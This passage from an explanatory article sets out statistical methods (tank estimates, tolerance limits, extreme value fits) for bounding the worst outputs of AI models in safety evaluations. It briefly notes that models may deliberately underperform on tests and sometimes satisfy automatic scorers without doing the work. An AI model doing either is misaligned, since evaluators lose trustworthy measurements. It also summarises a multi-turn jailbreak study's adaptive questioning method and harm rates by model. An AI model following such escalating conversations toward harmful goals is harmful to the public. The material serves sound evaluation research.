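| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12% | 2.17 |

The average lag can be misleading on its own because it covers only the crossings that the tests detect. When the weaker suite loses most of its sensitivity above 6, its average lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27 because the suite now misses 41% of crossings, mostly ones it would have detected late.

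Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current estimate, the shortfall grows as AI systems improve, but testing only around the danger line gives them little warning that systems are approaching it. The researchers also expect competition to make this worse, because it leaves developers less time to build tests for the highest levels.

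### The tank problem as a special case

Bova and colleagues do not discuss the tank problem, but their model includes it. Take k scores that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, and suppose none of them is above u. Each is then equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to u, so the chance that one of the k falls in a thin slice just below u is k/u times the width of the slice. The test sensitivity is therefore

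r(u) = k/u

The integral of k/u from y to θ is k × ln(θ/y), and the formula becomes

P(m ≤ y) = (y/θ)ᵏ

This is the distribution of the sample maximum from which the continuous tank estimate follows.

The gap correction also has a counterpart. When the sensitivity r is constant, the average gap is about 1/r. In the tank problem, the sensitivity at m is k/m, so 1/r is m/k, exactly the amount the tank formula adds. In both cases, the correction is one divided by the sensitivity of the tests near the top. If there are no tests above some level, as with an exhausted task suite, r is zero above that level and no finite correction is large enough.

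Finding r is difficult. The wartime analysts could calculate it from the number of captured tanks because they assumed that all serial numbers were equally likely to turn up. Evaluators have to know how reliably their tests would detect dangers greater than any they have seen. Bova and colleagues looked at two real sets of evaluations, METR's software tasks and Apollo Research's tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals through deception). They concluded that the published pass rates did not give values of r, and called for separate experiments on how well each test works. They also warned that an AI system might deliberately do badly on a test, so r could fall just as the danger rises.

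Without r, the highest level passed is only a lower bound. Bova and colleagues treat it as one and leave a matching upper bound to future work.

### Which scale to use

The tank estimate depends on how the values are spaced. Consecutive serial numbers always differ by one tank, but the difference between severity scores of 60 and 61 depends on the judge's instructions, and a different evaluator could reasonably have spaced the scores differently.

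Suppose the highest of 20 scores is 60. The formula m(1 + 1/k) gives 63. Now suppose the evaluator squares every score first, perhaps because severe outputs seem much worse than mild ones. The highest becomes 3,600, the estimate 3,780, and its square root is 61.5. Taking square roots of the scores instead and squaring the result gives 66.2. The 95% upper limit, m × 20^(1/k), varies even more:

| Scores used in the formula | Estimate of the maximum | 95% upper limit |
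|---|---|---|
| Squared | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| As given | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Square roots | 66.2 | 81.0 |

With a danger line at 75, the same 20 responses would place the model below the line on two of these scales and possibly above it on the third.

The formula assumes that scores are evenly spread, which can be true on at most one of these scales. The estimate also depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator adds 100 to every score, the highest becomes 160 and the estimate becomes 168, which is 68 on the original scale.

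METR's curves use the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. Suppose a model's longest success in 20 trials is a 30-hour task. The tank formula gives 31.5 hours when applied to the time in hours, and 35.6 hours when applied to the logarithm of that time. If the time is measured in minutes before taking the logarithm, the estimate rises to 43.6 hours, because the formula measures from zero, and the logarithm is then zero at one minute instead of one hour.

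Equal steps on the logarithmic scale don't mean equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared this with the time people took. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Using their difficulty scores in the tank formula would not solve the problem, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary.

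An evaluator who can't defend one scale over the others has a good reason to count how many trials cross a fixed danger threshold instead of estimating the maximum. Stretching the scale moves the scores and the threshold together, so the count stays the same.

### When the judge makes the maximum

Counting also gives some protection against a judge's errors, which affect a maximum more than almost any other statistic. Suppose a model's responses all deserve a severity score of 30, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The average of 1,000 scores will be very close to 30, but the highest will be about 46, because the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

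More trials make this worse. The expected highest score is about 42.5 after 100 trials and 49 after 10,000, even though the model has not become more harmful. The gap correction doesn't help, because it can only raise the estimate. After 1,000 trials, it adds less than 0.05 points.

Real responses differ in severity, which makes the error harder to see. Suppose the true severities also follow a bell curve, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the judge is the same. Among 1,000 responses, the highest score will average about 66. The response that received it will have a true severity of only about 59 on average, because a response is more likely to get the highest score if the judge has overrated it. The worst response in the sample will have a true severity of about 62 on average, and it may well be a different one.

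METR found the same effect in the lengths of its tasks. When several people complete a task, their times vary so much that only about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than those times suggest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR estimated that correcting for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though this estimate is very uncertain. When METR added a similar amount of noise in simulations, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

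METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which probably makes horizons too low instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

For severity scores, the simplest remedy is to score the top responses again. An evaluator could score each of the 50 highest 25 more times and average only the new scores. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the error's standard deviation from 5 to 1. Including the original score would bring back part of the error, because the response was selected for that score.

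Rescoring doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time, such as treating a refusal to discuss bombs as harmful, so someone has to read the highest-scoring responses. METR does something similar for its software tasks, where a model sometimes satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR calculates a horizon.

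## Bounds that hold whatever the distribution looks like

The tank formula depends on how scores are spread, but some bounds depend only on the order of the scores. These bounds hold for any distribution and on any scale, as long as the trials are independent and come from the same population as the outputs the evaluator wants to know about. They limit how often outputs will score above the sample maximum, but not how far above it they will score.

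### The chance of beating the sample maximum

Suppose an evaluator has run k trials and is about to run one more. Nothing distinguishes the new trial from the earlier ones except its place in the queue, so each of the k + 1 trials is equally likely to get the highest score. The chance that the new one beats the sample maximum, m, is

1 / (k + 1)

With n more trials there are n + k in all, and the chance that the highest score belongs to one of the n later ones is

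n / (n + k)

If scores can tie, these figures become upper limits, because a later trial may equal m without beating it.

After 520 trials, the next trial has a 1 in 521 chance of setting a new record. The chance of at least one new record is 50% over another 520 trials and 99.95% over another million. A company whose users make a million attempts like the red team's should therefore expect at least one output worse than any the red team saw, unless m is already at the top of the judge's scale.

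With p = 1/521, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives 63% for the second 520 trials. The correct figure is 50% because all the later trials have to beat the same m. If the red team happened to get an unusually high score, every later trial has a poor chance of beating it, so the later trials tend to fail together.

### How many outputs lie above it

The chance of 1/(k + 1) is an average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. In an unlucky sample, m is low and many more outputs lie above it. To allow for this, take a small share ε and find the score that exactly this share of outputs exceeds. More than ε of the outputs can lie above m only if all k trials fall below that score, and the chance of that is

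(1 − ε)ᵏ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

In 95% of samples, the share of outputs above m is smaller than this limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/k for k above about 30.

Statisticians call m a tolerance limit when it has this kind of guarantee. An evaluator needs 59 trials to cover 95% of outputs with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. Covering 99% of outputs with the same confidence takes 299 trials.

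| Trials (k) | Chance that the next trial beats m | Chance that one of 1,000 more beats m | Share of outputs above m, 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.7% | 94% | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 77% | 1.00% |
| 520 | 0.19% | 66% | 0.57% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.03% |

An evaluator who suspects that the judge got the top score wrong can use the second-highest score instead. More than 5% of outputs can lie above that score only if at most one trial falls in the top 5%, and it takes 93 trials to bring the chance of this below 5%. That is 34 more trials than using the highest score requires, but the guarantee still holds if the top score is a false alarm.

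### Why severity stays unlimited

Suppose a rule turns any 520 scores into an upper limit on the true maximum, and the limit is supposed to hold in at least 95% of samples from any population. If all 520 scores are 30, the rule has to return some number, say 50. But a model could score 30 on 99.5% of its responses and 51 on the rest. The chance that all 520 of its scores are 30 is 0.995⁵²⁰, or 7.4%. In those samples the rule returns 50, which is below the true maximum of 51, so it fails more than 5% of the time.

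The same argument rules out any other answer below the top of the judge's scale. It doesn't apply to the tank formula, because the formula assumes an evenly spread population, which can't have a small group of outputs far above all the others. A language model that nearly always refuses could easily have such a group.

### The expected best of n trials

Instead of estimating the true maximum, an evaluator can choose a number of attempts, n, and estimate the highest score they would produce on average. Machine-learning researchers took up this problem because they often train a neural network several times and report only the best result, which tends to improve with the number of runs. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, argue that "best performance" means little unless researchers say how many runs they chose from. Results that follow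 a bell curve have no upper limit. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the best possible run may be too unlikely to matter in practice. For a bell curve, the expected best result is 1.16 standard deviations above the average with five runs and 1.54 with ten.

When the distribution is unknown, the evaluator can estimate the expected best of n trials by averaging the highest scores from every possible group of n among the k observed scores. For example, the scores 19, 40, 42 and 60 form six pairs. The highest score is 40 in one pair, 42 in two and 60 in three, so the estimate for the best of two is 50.7. The estimate is unbiased because each group is a random sample of n trials.

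There is no need to list the groups. If the scores are in rising order, the share of groups in which the j-th score is the highest is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(k, n)

This is the probability from the tank problem, with ranks in place of serial numbers. The k scores correspond to all the tanks Germany built, and the n scores in a group correspond to the captured ones. Here, though, we know the total and use it to calculate the likely maximum.

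Bajgar and colleagues used a slightly different estimate, which lets the same score enter a group more than once. For the four scores above it gives 48.1, because pairs such as 19 with 19 pull the average down. Jesse Dodge and colleagues recommended the same estimate in 2019. In 2020, Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary, and they proposed the unbiased version.

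They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores. With 50 scores and n = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampled scores can never exceed m, so the intervals understate the uncertainty at the top.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that bias is only part of an estimate's error. They simulated samples of 30 scores from a bell curve and compared the two estimates with a third of their own. The unbiased estimate varied most from sample to sample. The third varied least but was on average the furthest below the true value. The 2019 estimate was in between on both measures and had the smallest average squared error.

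They then took 100 real training runs for each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them, to see how often each estimate picked the wrong classifier as the better one. The unbiased estimate was wrong most often. In this experiment n was equal to k, so there was only one possible group and the unbiased estimate was the sample maximum. Ranking AI models by the single worst output that each produced in testing could be unreliable for the same reason.

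Dodge and colleagues recommend the 2019 estimate, which makes sense for choosing between classifiers but is harder to justify for harmful outputs. Squared error treats an underestimate the same as an equally large overestimate, but a developer who underestimates how harmful the worst output could be may release a dangerous model.

### Success within n attempts

When each trial either succeeds or fails, the expected best of n is the chance of at least one success in n attempts. Programmers know the measure as pass@k, although the k in that name is the number of attempts, which is n here. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. If c of the k trials succeed, their estimate is

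1 − C(k − c, n) / C(k, n)

The fraction is the share of groups of n trials that contain no success. Averaged over all possible test results, the estimate is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success in one trial.

Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. If one sample in 200 solves a problem, the formula puts the chance of solving it within 100 attempts at 50%, because the single success is equally likely to fall in either half of the samples. Putting the observed rate of 0.5% into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 39%, and this method underestimates the chance on average. The formula's estimate is unbiased, but it varies widely when successes are rare. If p is 0.5%, 37% of tests with 200 samples will contain no success, and the estimate will then be zero.

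The best temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, also depended on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since more varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. A red team that tests only at the temperature that suits ordinary users may therefore underestimate what someone could get by sampling many times.

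*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises researchers for misusing the formula by treating separate checks on one program as separate attempts. The formula requires enough independent attempts at the same prompt, relative to n.

No formula gives an unbiased estimate from k trials of the chance of at least one success in n attempts when n is greater than k. With one trial, for example, the estimate has one value for a failure and another for a success, so its average is a straight line when plotted against p. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 2p − p², a curve that no straight line matches for every p. In general, the average of any estimate from k trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most k, while the chance of at least one success in n attempts has degree n. Estimating that chance for n > k requires an assumption about the tail, or about how chances of success differ between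 prompts.

### When no trial is harmful

After a clean test, meaning one with no harmful output, the unbiased estimate is zero for every n up to k, so an upper limit is more useful. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ᵏ, and setting this to 0.05 gives the same limit as before, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k. The only difference is that the evaluator fixed the danger threshold in advance instead of using the highest score.

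James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications. After 50 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only a disaster rate above about 6%.

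The limit is also weak over long runs of attempts. After 520 clean trials, the 95% limit on the chance of at least one harmful output is 26% for the next 52 attempts and 95% for the next 520.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using such cautious limits in further calculations. Multiplying the 0.57% limit from 520 clean trials by a billion requests gives 5.7 million harmful outputs, but the test is not evidence that this figure is likely. Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis that starts from what people already know about the event. For a new kind of AI model, though, developers and their critics may disagree about what is already known. Priors meant to express ignorance also give different results. After 520 clean trials, a flat prior gives an expected rate of 0.19%, and the Jeffreys prior, another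 standard choice, gives half that.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, separates the strength of the evidence from the prior. The analysis compares two possible harm rates, a worrying rate p and an acceptable one half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test at the worrying rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ᵏ

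To get the new odds of the worrying rate, multiply its prior odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so even odds fall to about 1 to 14. With a worrying rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so even odds fall only to 0.77, which still gives the worrying rate a 44% chance.

Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given budget the "evidential ceiling". Solving the formula for k shows how many prompts a clean test needs:

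| What a clean test achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The required number of prompts also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the test has to cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a worrying rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

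Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that many, a clean test can halve the odds only if the worrying rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and the boundary is inversely proportional to it, so ten million automated trials would lower the boundary to 1.4 in ten million. A more sensitive judge could also help by counting milder outputs, which occur more often. Kaur does not say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

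In the same comparison, if one of the 520 prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio for a worrying rate of 0.1% is 1.54, which is stronger evidence than the 0.77 from a clean test. The two results are equally strong when the worrying rate is about 0.69/k for k prompts, or 0.133% for 520. Above that rate, the clean test is stronger, and Kaur offers this as a reply to people who think benchmarks are worthless.

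The reply is weaker than it sounds. Kaur's example uses a rate of 1%, at which a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output (on a logarithmic scale). But a model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a test with only one is also evidence for the acceptable rate. Only for rates between 0.133% and 0.267% do the two results support opposite conclusions and the clean test provide the stronger evidence.

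A better way to strengthen a clean result is to use tests that dangerous models usually fail and safe ones usually pass. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would not change the odds. These percentages are invented, and measuring the success rate on dangerous models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

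Kaur also audited eight published test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to make a clean result unlikely at a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. At that lower rate, a model would get a clean result on the widely used AdvBench suite, which has 520 prompts, 59% of the time. Comparing two models is harder. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

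The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumes the harm rates. XSTest contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. So the figures describe what a test of a given size could show, and can't rank the suites by quality. All these calculations also assume that the prompts are independent and have the same chance of harm. Kaur claims no new mathematics and describes the derivation as a special case of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's result.

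### Limits for whole conversations

A user who wants something harmful may work towards it over several questions. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) present a method called C3LLM that treats each conversation as one trial, since separate conversations can be independent even when the questions within one are not. They argue that with enough possible conversations, one that produces a catastrophic answer can be found for any language model, so they estimate how often such conversations occur.

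Their main tests covered 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions that were related to it but less openly harmful, and the researchers kept 100. They linked pairs of questions that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates. They then defined four ways to draw a random conversation of five questions:

- Pick questions at random, adding a jailbreak to each with a 20% chance.
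- Follow links from one question to the next.
- Follow links along a path that ends close to the harmful goal.
- Adapt to the model, usually moving towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

For each goal and each method, the researchers ran 50 conversations and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether any answer gave away the harmful information. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval from the number of harmful conversations, using the Clopper–Pearson method. This method extends the exact calculation behind the rule of three to tests that do find harm. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so if none of the 50 conversations is harmful, the upper limit is 7.1%. It would be 5.8% if the whole 5% chance of error were allowed at the upper end.

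For cybercrime, the typical intervals (medians over the 40 goals) under two of the methods were:

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

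Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova Premier. They attribute that model's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content.

Each confidence interval applies only to the conversations its method can generate. Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer with random questions than with adaptive ones, and both intervals can be correct because they describe different populations of conversations. Neither interval applies to conversations with real users or the most skilled attacker. Both also depend on GPT-4o's judgements being correct.

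Wang and colleagues compared their lower limits with the harm rates from fixed sets of prompts. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the rate for single questions in 157 of 160 cases, but more than five points above the rate for fixed five-question conversations in only 22. Most of the extra harm therefore came from asking several questions in a row, which a fixed set of conversations would also have revealed. Random sampling adds a confidence interval, but with 50 conversations the interval is wide. Getting the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations with no harmful response for each goal and method.

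## Estimating an upper limit from the shape of the tail

To estimate an upper limit on how severe outputs can be, and not just how often severe ones occur, an evaluator has to assume something about the tail of the score distribution. The tank formula assumes that scores are evenly spread, so its estimates are far too low when top scores are rare, as they probably are for harmful outputs.

### When top scores are rare

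Suppose severity scores follow a Beta(2,4) distribution scaled to run from 0 to 100. If x is the score divided by 100, the probability density is proportional to x(1 − x)³. The average score is 33, about one score in 150 is above 80, and about one in 2,200 is above 90. The true maximum is 100, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

With 20 trials, the highest score is typically about 69. The tank formula adds 3.5 points, when the real gap is 31. Its 95% upper limit, m × 20^(1/k), reaches 100 only if the highest score is above 86, which happens in about 3% of samples. More trials make the coverage worse:

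| Trials (k) | Typical highest score | Real gap | Tank correction | Samples in which the "95%" limit reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 3.5 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 83.2 | 16.8 | 0.42 | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 0.045 | 0.000005% |

The reason is that the correction shrinks much faster than the gap. Let g be the distance from the true maximum, as a fraction of the range. Near the top, the share of scores within g of the maximum is about 5g⁴. The highest of k scores usually lies where this share is about 1/k, so the gap is roughly

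(5k)^(−1/4)

Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many trials. The same increase divides the tank correction by about 16, because the correction is proportional to 1/k.

With 200 trials, the evaluator could notice that the scores aren't evenly spread, because scores spread evenly up to 84 would average 42 instead of 33. With 20 trials, the average varies too much from sample to sample to show this reliably. To find a better correction, the evaluator also needs to know how quickly scores thin out near the top.

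### Three types of tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent measurements. As the number of measurements grows, the distribution of the highest one, suitably shifted and rescaled, may settle into a fixed shape. If it does, that shape must belong to one of three families, and the tail index ξ determines which:

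| Tail index | Family | Behaviour of the tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ below 0 | Reverse Weibull | Stops at a finite endpoint | Evenly spread scores (ξ = −1), Beta(2,4) scores (ξ = −0.25) |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Falls off exponentially or in a similar way | Bell curve |
| ξ above 0 | Fréchet | Falls off more slowly, with no endpoint | Pareto distribution, often used for large fortunes |

When ξ is negative, the gap between the sample maximum and the upper limit shrinks in proportion to k^ξ, which is 1/k for evenly spread scores and k^(−1/4) for the Beta(2,4) scores. If ξ is −0.1, ten times as many trials reduce the gap by only about a fifth.

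To estimate ξ, an analyst usually picks a high threshold u and looks only at the scores above it. For a high enough threshold, the amounts by which scores exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst chooses the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

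If ξ is negative, the chance falls to zero when y reaches −σ/ξ. The endpoint is therefore

u − σ/ξ

If ξ is zero or positive, the fitted distribution has no endpoint. The tank problem is the special case ξ = −1, where the formula reduces to 1 − y/σ and the scores are spread evenly between u and u + σ.

Small changes in ξ can move the endpoint a long way. With a threshold of 60 and σ = 10, a ξ of −0.5 puts the endpoint at 80, −0.25 puts it at 100, and −0.1 puts it at 160. Of 520 Beta(2,4) scores, about 45 would be above 60. A standard formula for large samples gives the standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ)/√j, where j is the number of scores above the threshold. If the fit gave −0.25, the 95% interval for ξ would run from about −0.47 to −0.03. Estimates of σ tend to fall as estimates of ξ rise, which narrows the range of endpoints somewhat. The range would still run from below 90 to around 300.

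Choosing the threshold also involves a compromise. A generalized Pareto distribution that matches the average and spread of all Beta(2,4) scores above 60 has its endpoint at about 97, even with unlimited data, because the approximation is still inaccurate at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 80 moves the endpoint to 99.5, but fewer than four of the 520 scores would be above 80.

### Using only the two highest scores

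Robson and Whitlock proposed a much simpler estimator in 1964. If r is the second-highest score, their estimate of the maximum is

2m − r

This adds the difference between the top two scores to the highest one. Their 95% upper limit adds 19 times that difference:

m + 19(m − r)

Both formulas assume that scores are evenly spread near the top. Given the second-highest score r, the highest score m is then equally likely to fall anywhere between r and the true maximum θ. On average, m falls halfway, so the estimate puts θ as far above m as m is above r. In 95% of samples, θ − m is less than 95% of θ − r. In those samples, m − r is more than 5% of θ − r, so θ − m is less than 19 times m − r.

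For the tank numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimate is 78 and the 95% limit is 402, compared with a limit of about 125 from the tank formula. The new limit is so high because it depends on a single difference, which varies a lot from sample to sample.

This method needs scores to be evenly spread only near the top, and when they aren't, it fails less badly than the German tank method. For the Beta(2,4) scores, its limit reaches the true maximum of 100 in about 83% of samples of 20 and 82% of samples of 200, compared with 3% and 0.005% for the German tank method. But the top two of 20 scores differ by about 8 points on average, which puts the limit near 220, more than twice the true maximum.

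Cooke published a more general limit in 1979. In terms of the tail index, it is

m + (m − r) / (0.95^ξ − 1)

The multiplier of m − r is 19 when ξ is −1, 77 when ξ is −0.25 and 194 when ξ is −0.1, and it grows without limit as ξ approaches zero. The evaluator therefore needs to know ξ but can't determine it from two scores.

Tied scores cause another problem. If a judge gives whole-number scores and the top two responses both get 80, the estimate and the upper limit are both 80. In *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) broke ties in a catalogue of Dutch earthquakes, which gave magnitudes to one decimal place, by adding small random amounts to the tied values. The difference between the top two values could therefore depend partly on chance.

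Gas extraction in the province of Groningen had caused these earthquakes, and engineers needed to know how strong the worst could be. The strongest of 250 had a magnitude of 3.6, about 0.1 above the next. The Robson–Whitlock estimate was 3.7. The 90% limit, which adds nine times the difference, was 4.5, and the 95% limit would be 5.5. Beirlant and colleagues compared nine estimators, and all gave a maximum between 3.61 and 3.80. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because they all depend on the same few large earthquakes. The Dutch meteorological institute had put the maximum at 3.3 in 1995, but the strongest earthquake, in 2012, reached 3.6.

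They also simulated earthquakes with known maxima. The further the true maximum lay beyond most of the data, the less often the 90% limits reached it. The limits from fitted tails were narrower than the one from the top two values, and too narrow. This is a problem for AI evaluations, because the limits are least reliable when the worst case is furthest from anything the testers have seen.

### The dispute over human lifespan

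Researchers have used the same methods for decades to study whether the human lifespan has an upper limit, and they still disagree despite having far more data than most AI evaluators.

*Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (Robben and Kleinow, 2026) uses data on everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022. About 22,000 Belgians and 27,000 Dutch people lived past 100, the threshold for the fit. The estimated ξ was −0.135 in Belgium and −0.114 in the Netherlands, and both 95% intervals were well below zero. These values imply a finite maximum lifespan, which differed by several years between social groups. For a widowed, native-born woman living in an institution at 100, the estimated maximum was about 116 years in Belgium and 117 in the Netherlands.

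But an international database of verified ages includes someone who lived to 122. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is there a cap on longevity?* that fits starting around age 100 can't be trusted at much higher ages. The risk of death rises until at least 105, so a generalized Pareto fit dominated by people of about 100 has to give a finite limit. They find that after about 109 the risk stops rising and the remaining years of life follow an exponential distribution (ξ = 0). Their estimates usually imply no upper limit, and their 95% intervals for the limit start at around 130 years.

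Robben and Kleinow found that their fit was good and that other thresholds gave similar results. But about 65% of the Belgians in the fit were last observed before age 102, and only 3% after 106, so the good fit is weak evidence about whether the risk of death levels off at 109. In *Human mortality at extreme age* (2021), Belzile, Davison and colleagues found that Italian and French data on people over 105 also fitted a constant risk after 108, and made a lifespan limit below 130 implausible.

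Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, reply that it hardly matters in practice whether a strict maximum exists, because the chance of living far beyond 120 is so small that it acts as a limit. If half of the people still alive died each year after 110, for example, about one in a million 110-year-olds would reach 130. But this kind of limit depends on how many people reach 110. An AI model may receive billions of requests, so a one-in-a-million response can't be dismissed in the same way. Forecasts for a given number of attempts, such as those Jones and colleagues make from elicitation probabilities, don't need an endpoint.

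### Tail fits for language models

The most direct test of these methods on language models suggests that estimates of ξ can be badly wrong even with thousands of responses. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model continued 30,000 text openings from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and the Detoxify classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

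The aim was to find out whether ξ distinguishes models that look alike on simpler measures. Before the full runs, Zhou set five conditions for comparing two models:

- Their average scores are nearly equal.
- The averages of their worst tenth of scores are nearly equal.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto fit for either model.
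- The estimates of ξ change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction.

A difference in ξ then counts only if it is larger than 0.10 and the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap. No pair of models met all these requirements, but several results would have looked convincing without them.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the prompts in one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The estimated ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. The pilot used the top 5% of scores, which left only 100 per condition. Although the fit test passed every time, the wide confidence intervals showed that the pilot estimates were imprecise. They ran from 0.24 to 1.00 without noise and from 0.65 to 1.33 with it.

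A more basic problem appeared in the full runs, where the estimates of ξ for the top 5% of scores were between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models. A positive ξ implies a tail with no upper limit, but Detoxify scores can't exceed 1. The fit test rejected three of the four fits. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, using only the top 1% of scores changed the estimate to −1.01, which implies a tail that ends abruptly.

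Zhou attributes the false values to the upper limit of the judge's scale. Detoxify gives nearly the same score, close to 1, to many different toxic texts. In one example, a violent threat in a story, a rant about football and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. When scores cluster near the top of the scale, the fitted ξ moves towards −1. Evenly spread scores also give ξ = −1, so an evaluator could mistake the effect of the judge's scale for evidence that the tank formula applies.

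To remove the ceiling, Zhou transformed each score s into its logit:

log(s / (1 − s))

This stretches the top of the scale. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Zhou then fitted the top 1% again, and the test no longer rejected any of the fits:

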